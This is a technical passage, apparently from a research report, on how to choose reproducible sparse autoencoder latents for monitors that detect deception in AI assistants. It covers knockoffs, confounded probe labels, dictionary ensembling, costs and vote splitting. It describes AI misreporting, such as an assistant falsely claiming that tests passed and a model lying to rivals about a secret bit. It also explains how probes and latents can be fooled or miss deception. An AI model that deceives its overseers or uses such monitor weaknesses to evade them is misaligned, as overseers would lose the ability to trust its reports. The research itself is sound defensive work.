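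The copy of a latent correlates with the other latents exactly as the original does, but it adds no information about the label. If the original is null, the classifier is equally likely to rely more on either one, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of latents with W at or below −t therefore estimates how many null latents have W at or above t. For example, if 40 latents have a W of at least 0.2 and three have a W of −0.2 or less, the ratio is (3 + 1)/40, or 10%, so all 40 pass at a target of 10%. This version is called knockoff+ because of the added 1, which makes the guarantee hold exactly for samples of any size.

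The added 1 also sets a minimum list length. At a target of 10%, knockoff+ keeps either no latents or at least ten, because the ratio is always above 1/10 with fewer. A developer who expects only five relevant latents would need a target of 20%. Redundant latents are also a problem, because if two carry exactly the same information, neither helps once the other is known, and both count as null.

The guarantee holds however the label relates to the latents, but it requires independent examples and a known distribution for the latents. Plentiful unlabelled conversations can help to estimate that distribution. *On the Construction of Knockoffs in Case-Control Studies* (2018) shows that valid copies can be constructed from the controls alone, which for a deception monitor would be honest conversations.

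### A trial on movie reviews

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied knockoffs to a dictionary of 32,768 latents for Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative movie reviews, using 4,096 sentences from the SST-2 dataset. He kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation and made one set of knockoff copies. At a target FDR of 10%, the threshold for W was 0.158, and 129 latents passed.

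He also reports a classifier with 77.4% accuracy, but this was measured on the training data, so it doesn't show how well the latents would work on new reviews. He attributes the accuracy to the 129 selected latents in one place and to all 512 latents plus their copies in another. The reported 5.4-fold gap in average W between selected and rejected latents is partly a result of using W to select them.

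Knockoffs limit false selections but not missed ones. Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest don't, but the second claim doesn't follow. He probably missed some informative latents because he used the equicorrelated construction, which makes every latent equally similar to its copy. Candès and colleagues warn that with many variables this leaves originals and copies almost indistinguishable, so real effects are hard to detect.

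The copies also came from a normal distribution. SAE latents are never negative and are zero on many inputs, so the copies don't have the right distribution, and the exact guarantee no longer applies. *Robust inference with knockoffs*, a 2018 theoretical analysis, shows that the FDR can rise as the assumed distribution of a variable, given the others, gets further from the true one.

Using normal copies for data that isn't normal may do little damage in practice. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic FDR Control with Model-X Knockoffs*, used normal copies of HIV mutation data, which are categorical, and the FDR stayed near its target in almost every case. They also prove that the FDR stays under control in large samples if W depends only on averages and correlations. Logistic regression weights depend on more than that, so the proof doesn't clearly cover the SST-2 trial. *Relaxing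 the Assumptions of Knockoffs by Conditioning* (2019) reports a simulation in which normal copies controlled the FDR well even though the variables were almost always −2, 0 or 2, but sparse latents are more lopsided than those variables. The 10% rate for the SST-2 movie reviews is a reasonable approximation, but nobody has tested it on SAE latents with known answers.

The activity filter is a bigger obstacle to finding deception features. It discarded more than 98% of the dictionary, and Enkhbayar acknowledges that it may miss rare but important latents. A latent that fires only when a model covers up a failure would rarely rank in the top 512.

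Using a single set of copies also makes the result unstable, because new random copies can lead to a different selection from the same data. Ren, Wei and Candès (2020), in *Derandomizing Knockoffs*, adapt an idea from stability selection. They repeat the procedure with new copies and keep the variables selected in at least half of the runs. Every run uses the full dataset, so repetition removes only the randomness of the copies. This method limits the expected number of false selections. To control the share of selections that are false, Ren and Barber (2022), in *Derandomized knockoffs*, average a measure of evidence for each variable over the runs. Sun, Cai and Zhong (2025), in *A General Stability Approach to False Discovery Rate Control*, find that this averaging misses real effects, especially among correlated variables. They rank variables by their combined scores instead, but their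 guarantee holds only in large samples.

### When the labels are confounded

Labels are confounded when something other than deception also distinguishes the deceptive examples from the honest ones. In an extreme case constructed for *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026), a model learned to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and to give a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit always matched the answer the model was supposed to give, so a probe trained only on those conversations could have been tracking either. On conversations with rivals, that probe's AUROC for the true bit was 0.006, almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000, though it also had about twice as many examples.

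Knockoffs couldn't have helped here. If two labels agree on every example, every W is the same for both, and so is every p-value.

Real datasets have milder versions of this problem. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected true answers from an ordinary assistant and false ones from personas such as a flat-earther, so the system prompt alone revealed which answers were false. When they placed both answers after the same persona prompt, the AUROC of a probe that reads the model's reply to "Did you lie?" fell from 0.90 to 0.33. Other probes turned out to track whether the model had followed its instructions. *Position* (2026) reports that existing probes also often fire on sarcasm and on deceptive lines that the model is only rehearsing or translating.

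Latents chosen because their activations differ between two groups of text have the same weakness. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) picked the 100 latents that best separated step-by-step reasoning from ordinary web text. They max-pooled each latent's activations and ranked the latents by the difference in averages, much as a typical SAE monitor does. Then they inserted into the ordinary text a few of the words that most strongly activate each latent. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents. For 248 of the others, they had a language model search for counterexamples, and judged none to be a genuine reasoning latent. The word-insertion result is stronger evidence than this search, which is a harsh test because a latent can be useful in a monitor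 even if a determined search can fool it.

Near-duplicate prompts also cause errors, because they make the sample look larger than it is. Suppose a developer generates 1,200 dialogues from 12 templates, six deceptive and six honest, with 100 dialogues each. If a latent's values have a correlation of 0.2 within a template, the variance of its average is 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8 times what a t-test assumes. The 1,200 dialogues then carry about as much information as 58 independent ones. A t statistic of 5 would pass Bonferroni correction for 65,536 latents, but accounting for the correlation reduces it to about 1.1, a value that chance often produces.

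### Better comparisons

Matched pairs remove many confounders by changing only whether the model deceives. Von Klinski and colleagues tested one probe trained on true and false answers to identical prompts. Its AUROC barely changed, from 0.906 to 0.901, when they put both answers after the same persona prompt. But it scored only 0.032 on a test where the true answer broke a formatting instruction and the false answer obeyed it. The training pairs had removed the prompt as a clue, but obedience could still distinguish true answers from false ones. The researchers' own probe scored 0.976 with the shared persona prompt. Its training data included questions where the system prompt demanded a wrong answer, so obeying meant answering falsely.

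For the payroll assistant, a developer could pair the reply "all 214 tests passed" with two logs, one where the tests passed and one where the run crashed. Because the reply is identical, its length and wording can't explain any difference in a latent's activation. A latent that tracks crashes could still distinguish the two cases, so the developer should also add replies that report a crash, paired with both logs. In a balanced set of all four combinations, a false report can be identified only by comparing the reply with the log.

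When exact pairs are impractical, the developer can compare examples within narrow groups. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) grouped prompts by task, answer and length in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* When they pooled the groups for a task, differences between groups typically accounted for most of a probe's weight.

The developer should also split training and test data by template, as when resampling the labels. But this doesn't help if all the templates share a confounder, such as a system prompt that orders the model to lie. Holding back a whole kind of deception is a stronger check. For example, a developer who chooses latents using instructed lies can test them on false progress reports that nobody requested.

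### Testing relevance and persistence in sequence

Ren and colleagues describe a two-stage design for genetic studies, in which one study proposes candidates and a second study, with new data, confirms them. A developer can do the same with latents:

1. Divide the labelled examples into sets A and B by template. Reserve at least one kind of deception for B.
2. Use set A to choose 50 candidates and to count their votes across 20 retrained dictionaries, as in the earlier procedure.
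3. Test the survivors on set B, using the reference dictionary. For each template, check whether the latent is higher in the deceptive version or the honest one.
4. Keep the latents that pass Bonferroni correction for the number of survivors.

The persistence test comes first because it leaves fewer latents to test on scarce labels. If 30 candidates pass, each needs a p-value below 0.05/30, or about 0.0017, which is a far easier threshold to meet than the one for a whole dictionary. Knockoffs would be a poor choice for this step because they might have to select either at least ten latents or none.

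The earlier rule of 18 votes out of 20 gives at most a 1% chance that any unreliable candidate (one with a selection probability of 0.5 or less) survives. The test on set B gives at most a 5% chance that any irrelevant candidate survives. The chance of either mistake is at most the sum of these, 6%, provided that the templates in B are independent and the comparisons are free of confounders.

The number of templates matters more than the number of dialogues. For an irrelevant latent, either version of a template is equally likely to have the higher value, so the chance that the deceptive version is higher in all of k templates is 1 in 2^k. With 30 survivors, set B needs at least ten templates, even if they all give the same result, so half of a 12-template collection would be too small. The developer can use set B only once. If they change the list after seeing the results, they need new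 templates to test it again.

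## What does training several dictionaries add, and what does it cost?

The procedure for finding persistent latents needs 21 dictionaries, one as the reference and 20 for voting. A developer who has trained that many could also combine them into one large dictionary, which would give the monitor more latents to use. Voting leaves the monitor with fewer latents, but it shows the developer how likely each one is to return after retraining. The two uses are easy to confuse because published work on combined dictionaries also reports better "stability".

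### Bagging and boosting

Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, adapt two methods from supervised learning. In naive bagging, they train J SAEs from different starting weights and average the reconstructions:

x̂ = (x̂₁ + … + x̂_J) / J

Ordinary bagging also trains each model on its own random resample of the data. Gadgil and colleagues skipped the resampling because they wanted to isolate the effect of the starting weights and because resampling such large datasets takes too much memory and storage.

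In boosting, each SAE after the first learns to rebuild whatever the earlier ones missed. If g_j(r) is the jth SAE's reconstruction of its input r, then

r₁ = x, and r_j = r_{j−1} − g_{j−1}(r_{j−1}) for later SAEs

x̂ = g₁(r₁) + … + g_J(r_J)

Both methods amount to putting the dictionaries side by side. The jth SAE's reconstruction is D_j z_j + d_j, so the bagged average is

x̂ = D₁(z₁/J) + … + D_J(z_J/J) + (d₁ + … + d_J)/J

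This is the decoder equation of a single SAE that has all J sets of latents, with every activation divided by J. Suppose eight SAEs each have an identical latent for error messages that fires at 2.4. The bagged dictionary then contains eight copies that each fire at 0.3, which add up to the original 2.4. Boosting also joins the dictionaries but does not divide the activations.

Averaging J SAEs reduces only the part of the reconstruction error that varies from seed to seed, which shrinks in proportion to 1/J. Boosting targets the errors that all the SAEs share, which averaging can't remove, and its later SAEs tend to learn narrower latents. In one boosted set for Pythia-160M, a latent from the first SAE responded to general programming vocabulary, while one from the last responded to specific terms such as "syntax error" and "Java".

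### A lenient measure of stability

Gadgil and colleagues combined eight SAEs on each of three language models, using a different SAE type for each model. They compared each combination with one ordinary SAE and with one expanded SAE that had as many latents as all eight together. For Gemma 2 2B, the ordinary SAE had about 16,000 latents, while the expanded SAE and the combined eight each had about 129,000.

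| Model | Measure | Ordinary SAE | Expanded SAE | Bagging | Boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L (ReLU) | Variance explained | 87.5% | 94.6% | 89.5% | 96.1% |
| | Stability score | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pythia-160M (TopK) | Variance explained | 90.6% | 98.7% | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| | Stability score | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Gemma 2 2B (JumpReLU) | Variance explained | 92.0% | 94.8% | 97.4% | 99.5% |
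| | Stability score | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.63 | 0.58 |

Boosting gives the best reconstruction on all three models. Both methods score far above the expanded SAE on stability, mostly because the expanded SAE is unusually unstable. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* also found that larger dictionaries matched each other less well. The expanded SAE may also have had too little training. Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens an SAE needs to converge grows roughly as its number of latents to the power 0.6, so eight times as many latents would need about 3.5 times as many tokens. But Gadgil and colleagues describe training all their SAEs on the same 800 million tokens.

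Bagging improves stability only slightly over an ordinary SAE, and the way stability is measured can explain the gain. Each method is run five times. For each latent in one run, the measure takes the highest cosine similarity with any latent in the other four runs, then averages over latents. A bagged run contains eight SAEs, so each of its latents is compared with the latents of 32 other SAEs, while a latent in an ordinary SAE is compared with those of only four. Bagging only puts finished dictionaries side by side, so its latents are the same kind as an ordinary SAE's and score higher because they have more chances to find a match.

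A reappearance probability is much stricter than a score based on the best match, because it measures how often a match turns up in a single new dictionary. A latent that reappears in only 5% of runs would have a match in at least one of four other dictionaries 19% of the time, and in at least one of 32 dictionaries 81% of the time. The best-match score would make this latent look fairly dependable, but a monitor that relied on it would lose the latent in 19 out of 20 retrainings.

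Bagging and boosting therefore do little to protect a monitor from retraining. Bagged SAEs can at least serve as voters, because each is an independent run with its own seed. The binomial calculation requires independent votes with a common probability, which rules out boosted SAEs because each depends on those before it and learns from a different input.

### What combined dictionaries can detect

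Having more latents to choose from might still make a monitor more accurate. Gadgil and colleagues tested this by classifying Amazon reviews by sentiment, code by programming language, news articles by topic, and European Parliament documents by language. They averaged each latent's activation over the tokens, picked the latent whose average differed most between the two classes, and fitted a logistic regression to that latent alone.

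On Gemma 2 2B, bagging raised accuracy on sentiment from 80% for the ordinary SAE to 88%, and on the other three tasks by two to four percentage points. Dictionary size alone doesn't explain these gains, because the expanded SAE had as many latents as the bagged dictionary and scored lower on all four tasks. This comparison is needed because having more latents to pick from can raise this kind of score by itself. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs with some parts frozen at their random starting values did about as well as fully trained ones on single-latent tests, because among tens of thousands of latents some will correlate with a concept by chance.

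The advantage of bagging disappeared when the classifier used several latents, as a monitor normally would. On Pythia-70M, going from one latent to five raised the ordinary SAE's average accuracy over the four tasks from 75% to 83%. Bagging rose only from 76% to 79% and was less accurate than the ordinary SAE on every task. The five best latents in a bagged dictionary are often copies of one another, so the extra four add little. Boosted dictionaries contain fewer copies and reached 84%, about the same as the ordinary SAE. Near-duplicate latents can also split the vote in a voting scheme.

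Redundancy is a bigger problem when a developer tries to remove information. In another experiment, Gadgil and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses using biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it learned to rely on gender. They then switched off the 20 latents most closely tied to gender and retrained the classifier. A score of 1 means this recovered all the accuracy lost to the bias, and 0 means none. On Pythia-70M, the ordinary SAE scored 0.039, bagging 0.021 and boosting 0.066, so none of them recovered much of that accuracy.

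The results on larger models were less consistent. On Pythia-160M, bagging beat the ordinary SAE on all four pairs of professions, scoring 0.70 against the SAE's 0.63 on the professor and nurse pair. On Gemma, several scores were negative, which means switching off latents made the classifier worse. Boosting was best on three pairs and worst on the fourth.

A related test checks whether switching off the latents for one class affects only that class. Bagging lowered the score sharply on both larger models, from 0.26 to 0.02 on Pythia-160M and from 0.10 to 0.02 on Gemma. The division by eight helps to explain the drop. If a concept has a copy in every SAE, switching off one copy removes only an eighth of its contribution, and a budget of 20 latents covers all the copies of just two concepts. A monitor only reads activations, so this result matters less for monitoring than the five-latent result.

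### A pooled dictionary without the copies

Gerasimov and colleagues combine dictionaries in a way that removes the copies and uses reappearance to decide what to keep:

1. Collect the decoder directions from several independently seeded SAEs.
2. Go through them in order, and add a latent to the pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there is below 0.7.
3. Estimate each pooled latent's reappearance probability from the source dictionaries.
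4. Use the 16,384 most reproducible latents as the starting point for a new SAE, and train it briefly.

The final training used about 2 million tokens, compared with a billion for each of the original SAEs. The GPT-2 experiments used up to 96 source dictionaries, but a few were enough. Even with four, most of the selected latents were ones that reappeared often, and adding more sources further reduced the unstable share.

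Four sources give only a rough estimate of how likely each latent is to reappear. A latent from one source can match in at most three others, and a latent with a 0.5 chance of reappearing in each would match in all three 12.5% of the time. This estimate may be good enough for choosing 16,384 latents for a dictionary, but it is weak evidence for choosing the few that a monitor depends on.

After the brief training, the pooled dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents did worse than a randomly initialized SAE trained on the same 2 million tokens. This fits another finding from the same study, that switching off stable latents damages reconstruction much more than switching off unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were switched off to allow for how rarely they fire.

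On SAEBench, a standard set of tests for SAEs, the pooled dictionary was about level with an ordinary one:

| Test | Ordinary SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Accuracy of automatic descriptions | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Affecting only the intended class | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The brief training also partly undid the selection. In the example shown, every chosen latent had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before training, but some fell below that afterwards. The training loss rewards good reconstruction but not reproducibility. Some directions found in only a minority of runs still help reconstruct the activations, so training turns some latents towards them. Gerasimov and colleagues take this as evidence that less stable directions can be useful rather than random.

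A developer could use a pooled dictionary as the reference dictionary, so that more candidates have a good chance of passing the vote. The votes would have to come from other dictionaries, trained on other text, and the developer would have to count them after the brief training, because the latents aren't final until then. Gerasimov and colleagues don't report how well two pooled dictionaries built from separate sets of runs match each other. A company that planned to build a new pool for every update would need to measure that.

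### The cost of training

Training time grows in proportion to the number of dictionaries. On one H100 graphics processor, Gadgil and colleagues needed about 11 hours to train an ordinary SAE for Gemma 2 2B. Training eight took 3.7 days with bagging and 5.2 days with boosting. Bagging can finish in about 11 hours on eight processors, but boosting has to train its SAEs one after another.

At the same rate, training the 21 dictionaries in the voting procedure would take almost ten days on one processor. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, that is about $700. *Gemma Scope* used 4 billion tokens for SAEs of similar size, five times as many as this estimate assumes. Training on that many would cost about $3,500, which a company that already runs a language model could easily afford.

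Gao and colleagues trained one of the largest dictionaries, with 16 million latents, on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. It has about a thousand times as many latents as one of the Gemma SAEs that Gadgil and colleagues trained, and it used 50 times as many tokens. Its encoder therefore needed roughly 50,000 times as much computation, ignoring any difference in activation width. Few teams would train 20 more dictionaries of that size just to find out which latents persist.

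Running the language model to produce the activations can take more computation than training the dictionary. Training a dictionary with n latents on activations of width d takes about 12 × n × d operations per token, which is about 0.45 billion for 16,384 latents and Gemma 2 2B's width of 2,304. Running that 2.6-billion-parameter model as far as its middle layer takes roughly 2.6 billion operations per token. Dictionaries that differ only in their seeds can share the same activations. *Gemma Scope* describes a system in which several training jobs read activations from one server, and estimates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once.

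The voting procedure can't use this saving, because each dictionary has to be trained on different text. Training each of 21 dictionaries on one token takes about 12 billion operations in total if they share the same text, and about 64 billion if they use separate blocks. Varying the text as well as the seed therefore takes about five times as much computation. However, each block needs to pass through the model only once, so the developer can use the activations as they are produced instead of storing them.

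Training each dictionary on less text would also save money, but fewer latents would match across dictionaries, and standard tests might not reveal the problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that a single latent detected a concept about as well in SAEs trained on 5 million tokens as in those trained on 500 million.

A developer who accepts weaker evidence could use ten voting dictionaries instead of twenty, which would nearly halve the cost but let more unreliable latents pass. Predictors that work from a single run, such as the one Lim and colleagues built, could remove weak candidates beforehand. Changing the training method could also make every dictionary more stable. *Aligned Training* (2026) ties each latent's encoder direction to its decoder direction, which made dictionaries from different seeds more alike on Gemma 2 2B. This method adds no training runs, but it doesn't tell the developer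 which latents will persist.

However many dictionaries the developer trains, it has to train a new set each time it changes the language model, the layer or the training recipe, because the votes from the old set no longer apply.

### The cost of running the monitor

The 20 voting dictionaries are not used once the monitor is running, but a combined dictionary adds computation for every token. Its encoder does one multiplication and one addition for each pair of latent and activation number, or 2 × n × d operations for n latents and d activation numbers. The table gives the totals for Gemma 2 2B, whose full forward pass takes about 5.2 billion operations per token (two for each parameter).

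| What the monitor computes | Operations per token | Share of a forward pass |
|---|---|---|
| Eight encoders of 16,384 latents | 604 million | 12% |
| One encoder of 16,384 latents | 75 million | 1.5% |
| 50 kept latents | 230,000 | 0.004% |
| One raw-activation probe | 4,600 | 0.0001% |

Adding 12% to the computation for every token is substantial for a service with many users. A large dictionary can add substantial computation even when used alone. *Gemma Scope* includes some with about a million latents, and running one of those encoders on Gemma 2 2B takes nearly as many operations as running the model itself. With 50 latents, the added computation is negligible, because each latent is like a linear probe with a cut-off.

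This saving depends on being able to compute one latent without the others. JumpReLU allows this because each latent has its own cut-off. TopK keeps only the 64 largest values for each token, so whether a latent fires depends on the other latents. A latent with a value of 1.4 fires if the 64th largest value is 1.1, but is set to zero if the 64th largest is 1.6. The monitor therefore has to compute all 16,384 values, and keeping only 50 latents saves no computation in the encoder.

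Boosting has a similar problem. The fifth SAE in a boosted set takes as input what the first four failed to reconstruct, so the monitor has to run all four before it can compute any latent from the fifth.

A developer can replace TopK with a fixed cut-off after training, as Tillman and Mossing did for their monitor. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) make this a standard step in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*. After training, they find the smallest activation kept in each of several batches and use the average as a single cut-off for every latent.

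Gao and colleagues found that replacing TopK with a fixed cut-off gave equally good reconstruction when the cut-off left fewer latents active on average than the k used in training, but worse reconstruction when it left more active. They removed this gap by adding a second training loss, computed with four times as many active latents and given an eighth of the weight, though this made reconstruction slightly worse at the original k.

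These comparisons average reconstruction over all latents, so an individual latent may still fire on different tokens after the change. The developer should therefore apply the cut-off before the base selector chooses any latents, so that the votes, the monitor's weights and its alarm threshold are all based on the activations the monitor will read.

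## What does a monitor miss if it keeps only stable features?

A strict vote removes unreliable latents, but it also removes some that a monitor needs. If several latents are interchangeable, the selector may pick each one too rarely for any to pass. A latent that responds to something rare may also fail the vote, because many retrained dictionaries don't learn it.

### Interchangeable latents split the vote

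Suppose four latents all fire on the same conversations, in which an assistant covers up a failure. An L1-penalised selector needs only one of them, and random variation in the sample determines which. Over many runs, each latent is selected about a quarter of the time. If the monitor keeps only latents selected in at least nine of ten runs, the chance that any of the four qualifies is about 1 in 8,500. The monitor would almost certainly have no latent for cover-ups, even though every run selected one.

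Faletto and Bien, in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove that this happens in a simple case. The outcome depends on a hidden variable and on a slightly less important visible one. The analyst has two proxies for the hidden variable, each equal to it plus a little noise. As the lasso's penalty falls, one of the proxies usually enters the model first. The other proxy then has little left to explain, so the less important variable enters next. In large samples, each proxy is among the first two variables about half the time, while the less important variable is among them almost every time. Stability selection ranks it above both proxies, although either proxy alone would predict the outcome better. The proof requires the noise in the proxies to shrink as the sample grows. With q equally good proxies, they expect each one's selection rate to approach 1/q.

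They also simulated a larger case, with 200 samples and 100 variables. Ten variables were proxies for an important hidden variable, ten had weaker effects of their own, and 80 were noise. Over 1,000 repetitions, stability selection tended to leave out all ten proxies, and it predicted worse than the plain lasso at most model sizes. Yet its selections varied the least of the four methods at most sizes, because it consistently ignored the proxies. A developer who judged monitors only by how little their latents change would have chosen the one that missed the most important signal.

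### Counting votes for a cluster

Their remedy is to group related variables into clusters before counting votes. A cluster gets a vote whenever the base selector picks at least one of its members. In the cover-up example, the cluster of four latents would get ten votes out of ten. Shah and Samworth's bound still holds, with clusters in place of variables, and so does the binomial count for retrained dictionaries. Both hold only if the developer fixes the clusters before counting any votes.

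The analyst then combines the members of each cluster into one variable. Faletto and Bien compare three ways to do this:

- a simple average, which is best if all members are equally noisy;
- an average weighted by how often the selector picked each member;
- the most frequently picked member alone, which is easiest to interpret but predicted worst in their simulations.

The ideal weight for a proxy is inversely proportional to the variance of its noise, so two proxies with noise variances of 0.1 and 0.4 should get weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Selection frequency is only a rough substitute for the ideal weight, but it worked well in a test that mixed five strong proxies with ten weak ones. It also gave the best predictions on real data, where genetic variants were used to predict when 1,058 samples of a small plant would flower.

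Averaging works well for latents that measure the same thing with different noise, but badly for latents that each cover different cases. Suppose four latents respond to four kinds of cover-up, and only one fires, at 2.0. Their average is 0.5, which may fall below the alarm threshold, while their maximum is still 2.0. A developer therefore needs to know why the latents in a cluster are related.

### How SAEs produce related latents

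One reason is feature splitting, in which several narrow latents replace a broad one, usually in a larger dictionary. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, leaving none for punctuation in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a real case in a Gemma Scope dictionary, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L".

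Split latents aren't interchangeable, and a selector with room for both may pick both. But each separates only some of the deceptive examples from the honest ones, so each is a weaker candidate than the broad latent would have been. If the selector can pick only 40 latents, it may leave out some of the narrow ones in any given run.

Chanin and colleagues also describe a less visible problem called feature absorption. In another Gemma Scope dictionary, latent 6510 seems to detect tokens that start with "s", but it does not fire on the word "short". A latent for "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with s" direction. When the researchers removed that component, switching off the "short" latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the first letter.

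The sparsity penalty encourages absorption whenever one feature implies another. Suppose "short" and "starts with s" are perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", two separate latents would each fire at 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2. A single latent pointing halfway between them can produce the same vector by firing at 1.41, with a lower penalty. A penalty that counts active latents would fall from 2 to 1. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in larger and sparser SAEs. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a comparison of many dictionaries in which average absorption rates reached about 35%.

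A monitor's latent for false reports of success might not activate on the payroll assistant's reply because a latent for test results has absorbed that case. The general latent could still win every vote because of other examples, so the votes would not reveal the gap. But absorption may not explain much of why latents fail to reappear. Paulo and Belrose point out that allowing more active latents makes absorption rarer, but in their experiments it made dictionaries from different seeds less alike. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test wasn't designed for the feedforward layers they studied.

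Pooling several dictionaries makes vote splitting worse. If eight dictionaries each contain the same latent for error messages, a selector that needs one copy will pick each about an eighth of the time. Removing near-duplicates, as Gerasimov and colleagues did for their pool, solves this but doesn't merge a broad latent from one dictionary with its narrower versions from another. *C²R* (2026) adds a training penalty for spreading one feature over several latents, which might reduce the problem at its source.

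### Forming the clusters

A developer can cluster latents by decoder direction or by how often they fire together, but the two methods can give opposite answers. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two latents can have identical decoder directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire together. Both can occur even when the dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly. They measure joint firing by

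E[h₁h₂] / √(E[h₁²] E[h₂²])

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations of the two latents and E is the average over inputs. Like cosine similarity, it equals 1 when the two activations are always proportional.

Decoder direction is better than joint firing for finding split latents. In an idealised split that Suvorikova and colleagues analyse, the narrow latents share the broad latent's direction, but each fires on a separate part of its inputs. If four narrow latents divide those inputs equally (weighted by squared activation), each has a cosine similarity of 1 with the broad latent but a joint-firing score of 0.5. Their joint-firing scores with one another are 0, so clustering by joint firing would put them in four separate clusters. Real split latents probably don't share a direction exactly, but *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) also defines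 splitting in terms of narrow latents that hardly overlap.

Joint firing is better than decoder direction for finding the latents that split a monitor's votes. The base selector receives one pooled value per latent for each conversation and no decoder directions, so a latent for error messages and a latent for crash reports can compete even if they point in different directions and fire on different tokens. The developer should therefore measure joint firing on the pooled values.

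Neither method reliably finds absorption. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the direction of a probe for "starts with s", and it fires where latent 6510 doesn't. Labels can help find such latents. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, use them to build groups of latents for image models. They pick the latent that best matches a labelled concept, remove the examples it covers, and repeat with the remaining examples until another latent no longer improves the match. These groups consistently matched the labelled concepts better than single latents did. For a monitor, a developer could start with a general latent and look for others that fire on the deceptive examples it misses. Because this method uses labels, the developer should form the groups on separate examples before any voting.

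Clusters can also become too broad. Some clustering methods add a latent if it is similar to any existing member, so a chain of similar pairs can join latents that have nothing in common. Broad clusters are also more likely to get votes by chance. If a selector picks 40 of 16,384 latents at random, a given cluster of ten gets a vote in about 2% of runs, but a cluster of 1,000 gets one in 92%. The large cluster would pass a nine-of-ten rule 81% of the time without containing anything relevant. The guarantee would still be correct, since the selector keeps picking something from the cluster, but a reviewer would learn nothing from it. The developer can limit the size of clusters in advance and check that one description fits all the members.

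### What unstable latents respond to

Clustering helps only if the concept appears in some form in most dictionaries. Many unstable latents have no counterpart to cluster with, so it matters what a monitor loses by dropping them.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents in their GPT-2 dictionaries fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones. They also had a language model describe each latent. Among latents whose descriptions worked well, "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions for unstable latents and 11.3% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. A typical unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", while a typical stable one responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. In a test on 100 latents, GPT-5 distinguished stable from unstable latents with 88% accuracy using only the descriptions.

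Switching off (masking) unstable latents harms reconstruction much less than switching off stable ones. The researchers also fed the altered reconstructions back into GPT-2. Switching off many unstable latents made GPT-2 only slightly worse at predicting the next token, while switching off far fewer stable ones did much more damage.

Paulo and Belrose found that unstable latents can still have accurate descriptions, which is a reason not to dismiss them. They scored each description by how well a language model could use it to predict whether the latent fires on a passage. Latents found in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many found in only one (unmatched latents) also scored well. An unmatched latent for country names in Supreme Court citations scored 0.865, and another for function words in legal and other formal text scored 0.91, compared with the average of 0.72. Paulo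 and Belrose picked these examples for their high scores, so the examples don't show how common such latents are. Stability was also only loosely linked to firing rate, since a significant number of unmatched latents fired more often than latents shared by all nine dictionaries.

The two studies are compatible, because a group can be less interpretable on average and still contain many clear latents. The experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights showed that a latent can have a good description without reflecting anything the model learned. A monitor can still use a latent without proof that it reflects something learned, as long as the latent fires on the misuse and rarely on anything else.

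### Small average effects and rare misuse

The masking experiments measure average loss on ordinary text, which contains very little of the misuse that most worries developers. Suppose a latent fires on one token in a million, only in requests about growing a dangerous pathogen. If switching it off raised the model's loss on those tokens from 3 to 6, the average loss would rise by 0.000003. A masking experiment would not detect so small a change, but the latent could be the only one that lets the monitor catch such requests.

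Surface-form latents may also help detect some kinds of misuse. Tokenizers often break the names of unusual chemicals and malware into fragments, so a latent that responds to a particular fragment might help detect those names. Many such latents would also fire on harmless words that contain the same fragment. Neither study tested unstable latents on misuse, so it is unknown how many would help a monitor.

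Training also puts rare concepts at a disadvantage, because a latent for something that seldom appears in the data does little to reduce the SAE's loss. Song and colleagues found that the least active latents matched worst between runs. Adding text about a rare concept to the training data, as Bricken and colleagues did with biology, might make its latents reappear in more runs, but the developer would have to add the same kind of text to every run, including future ones.

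### How often the vote discards useful latents

A voting rule's power is the chance that it keeps a latent the developer would want. The table shows this chance for rules that require only a match in each run.

| Reappearance probability | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 18 of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 63% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 85% | 15% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 97% | 38% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 99.8% | 74% | 68% |
| 0.95 | over 99.9% | 91% | 92% |

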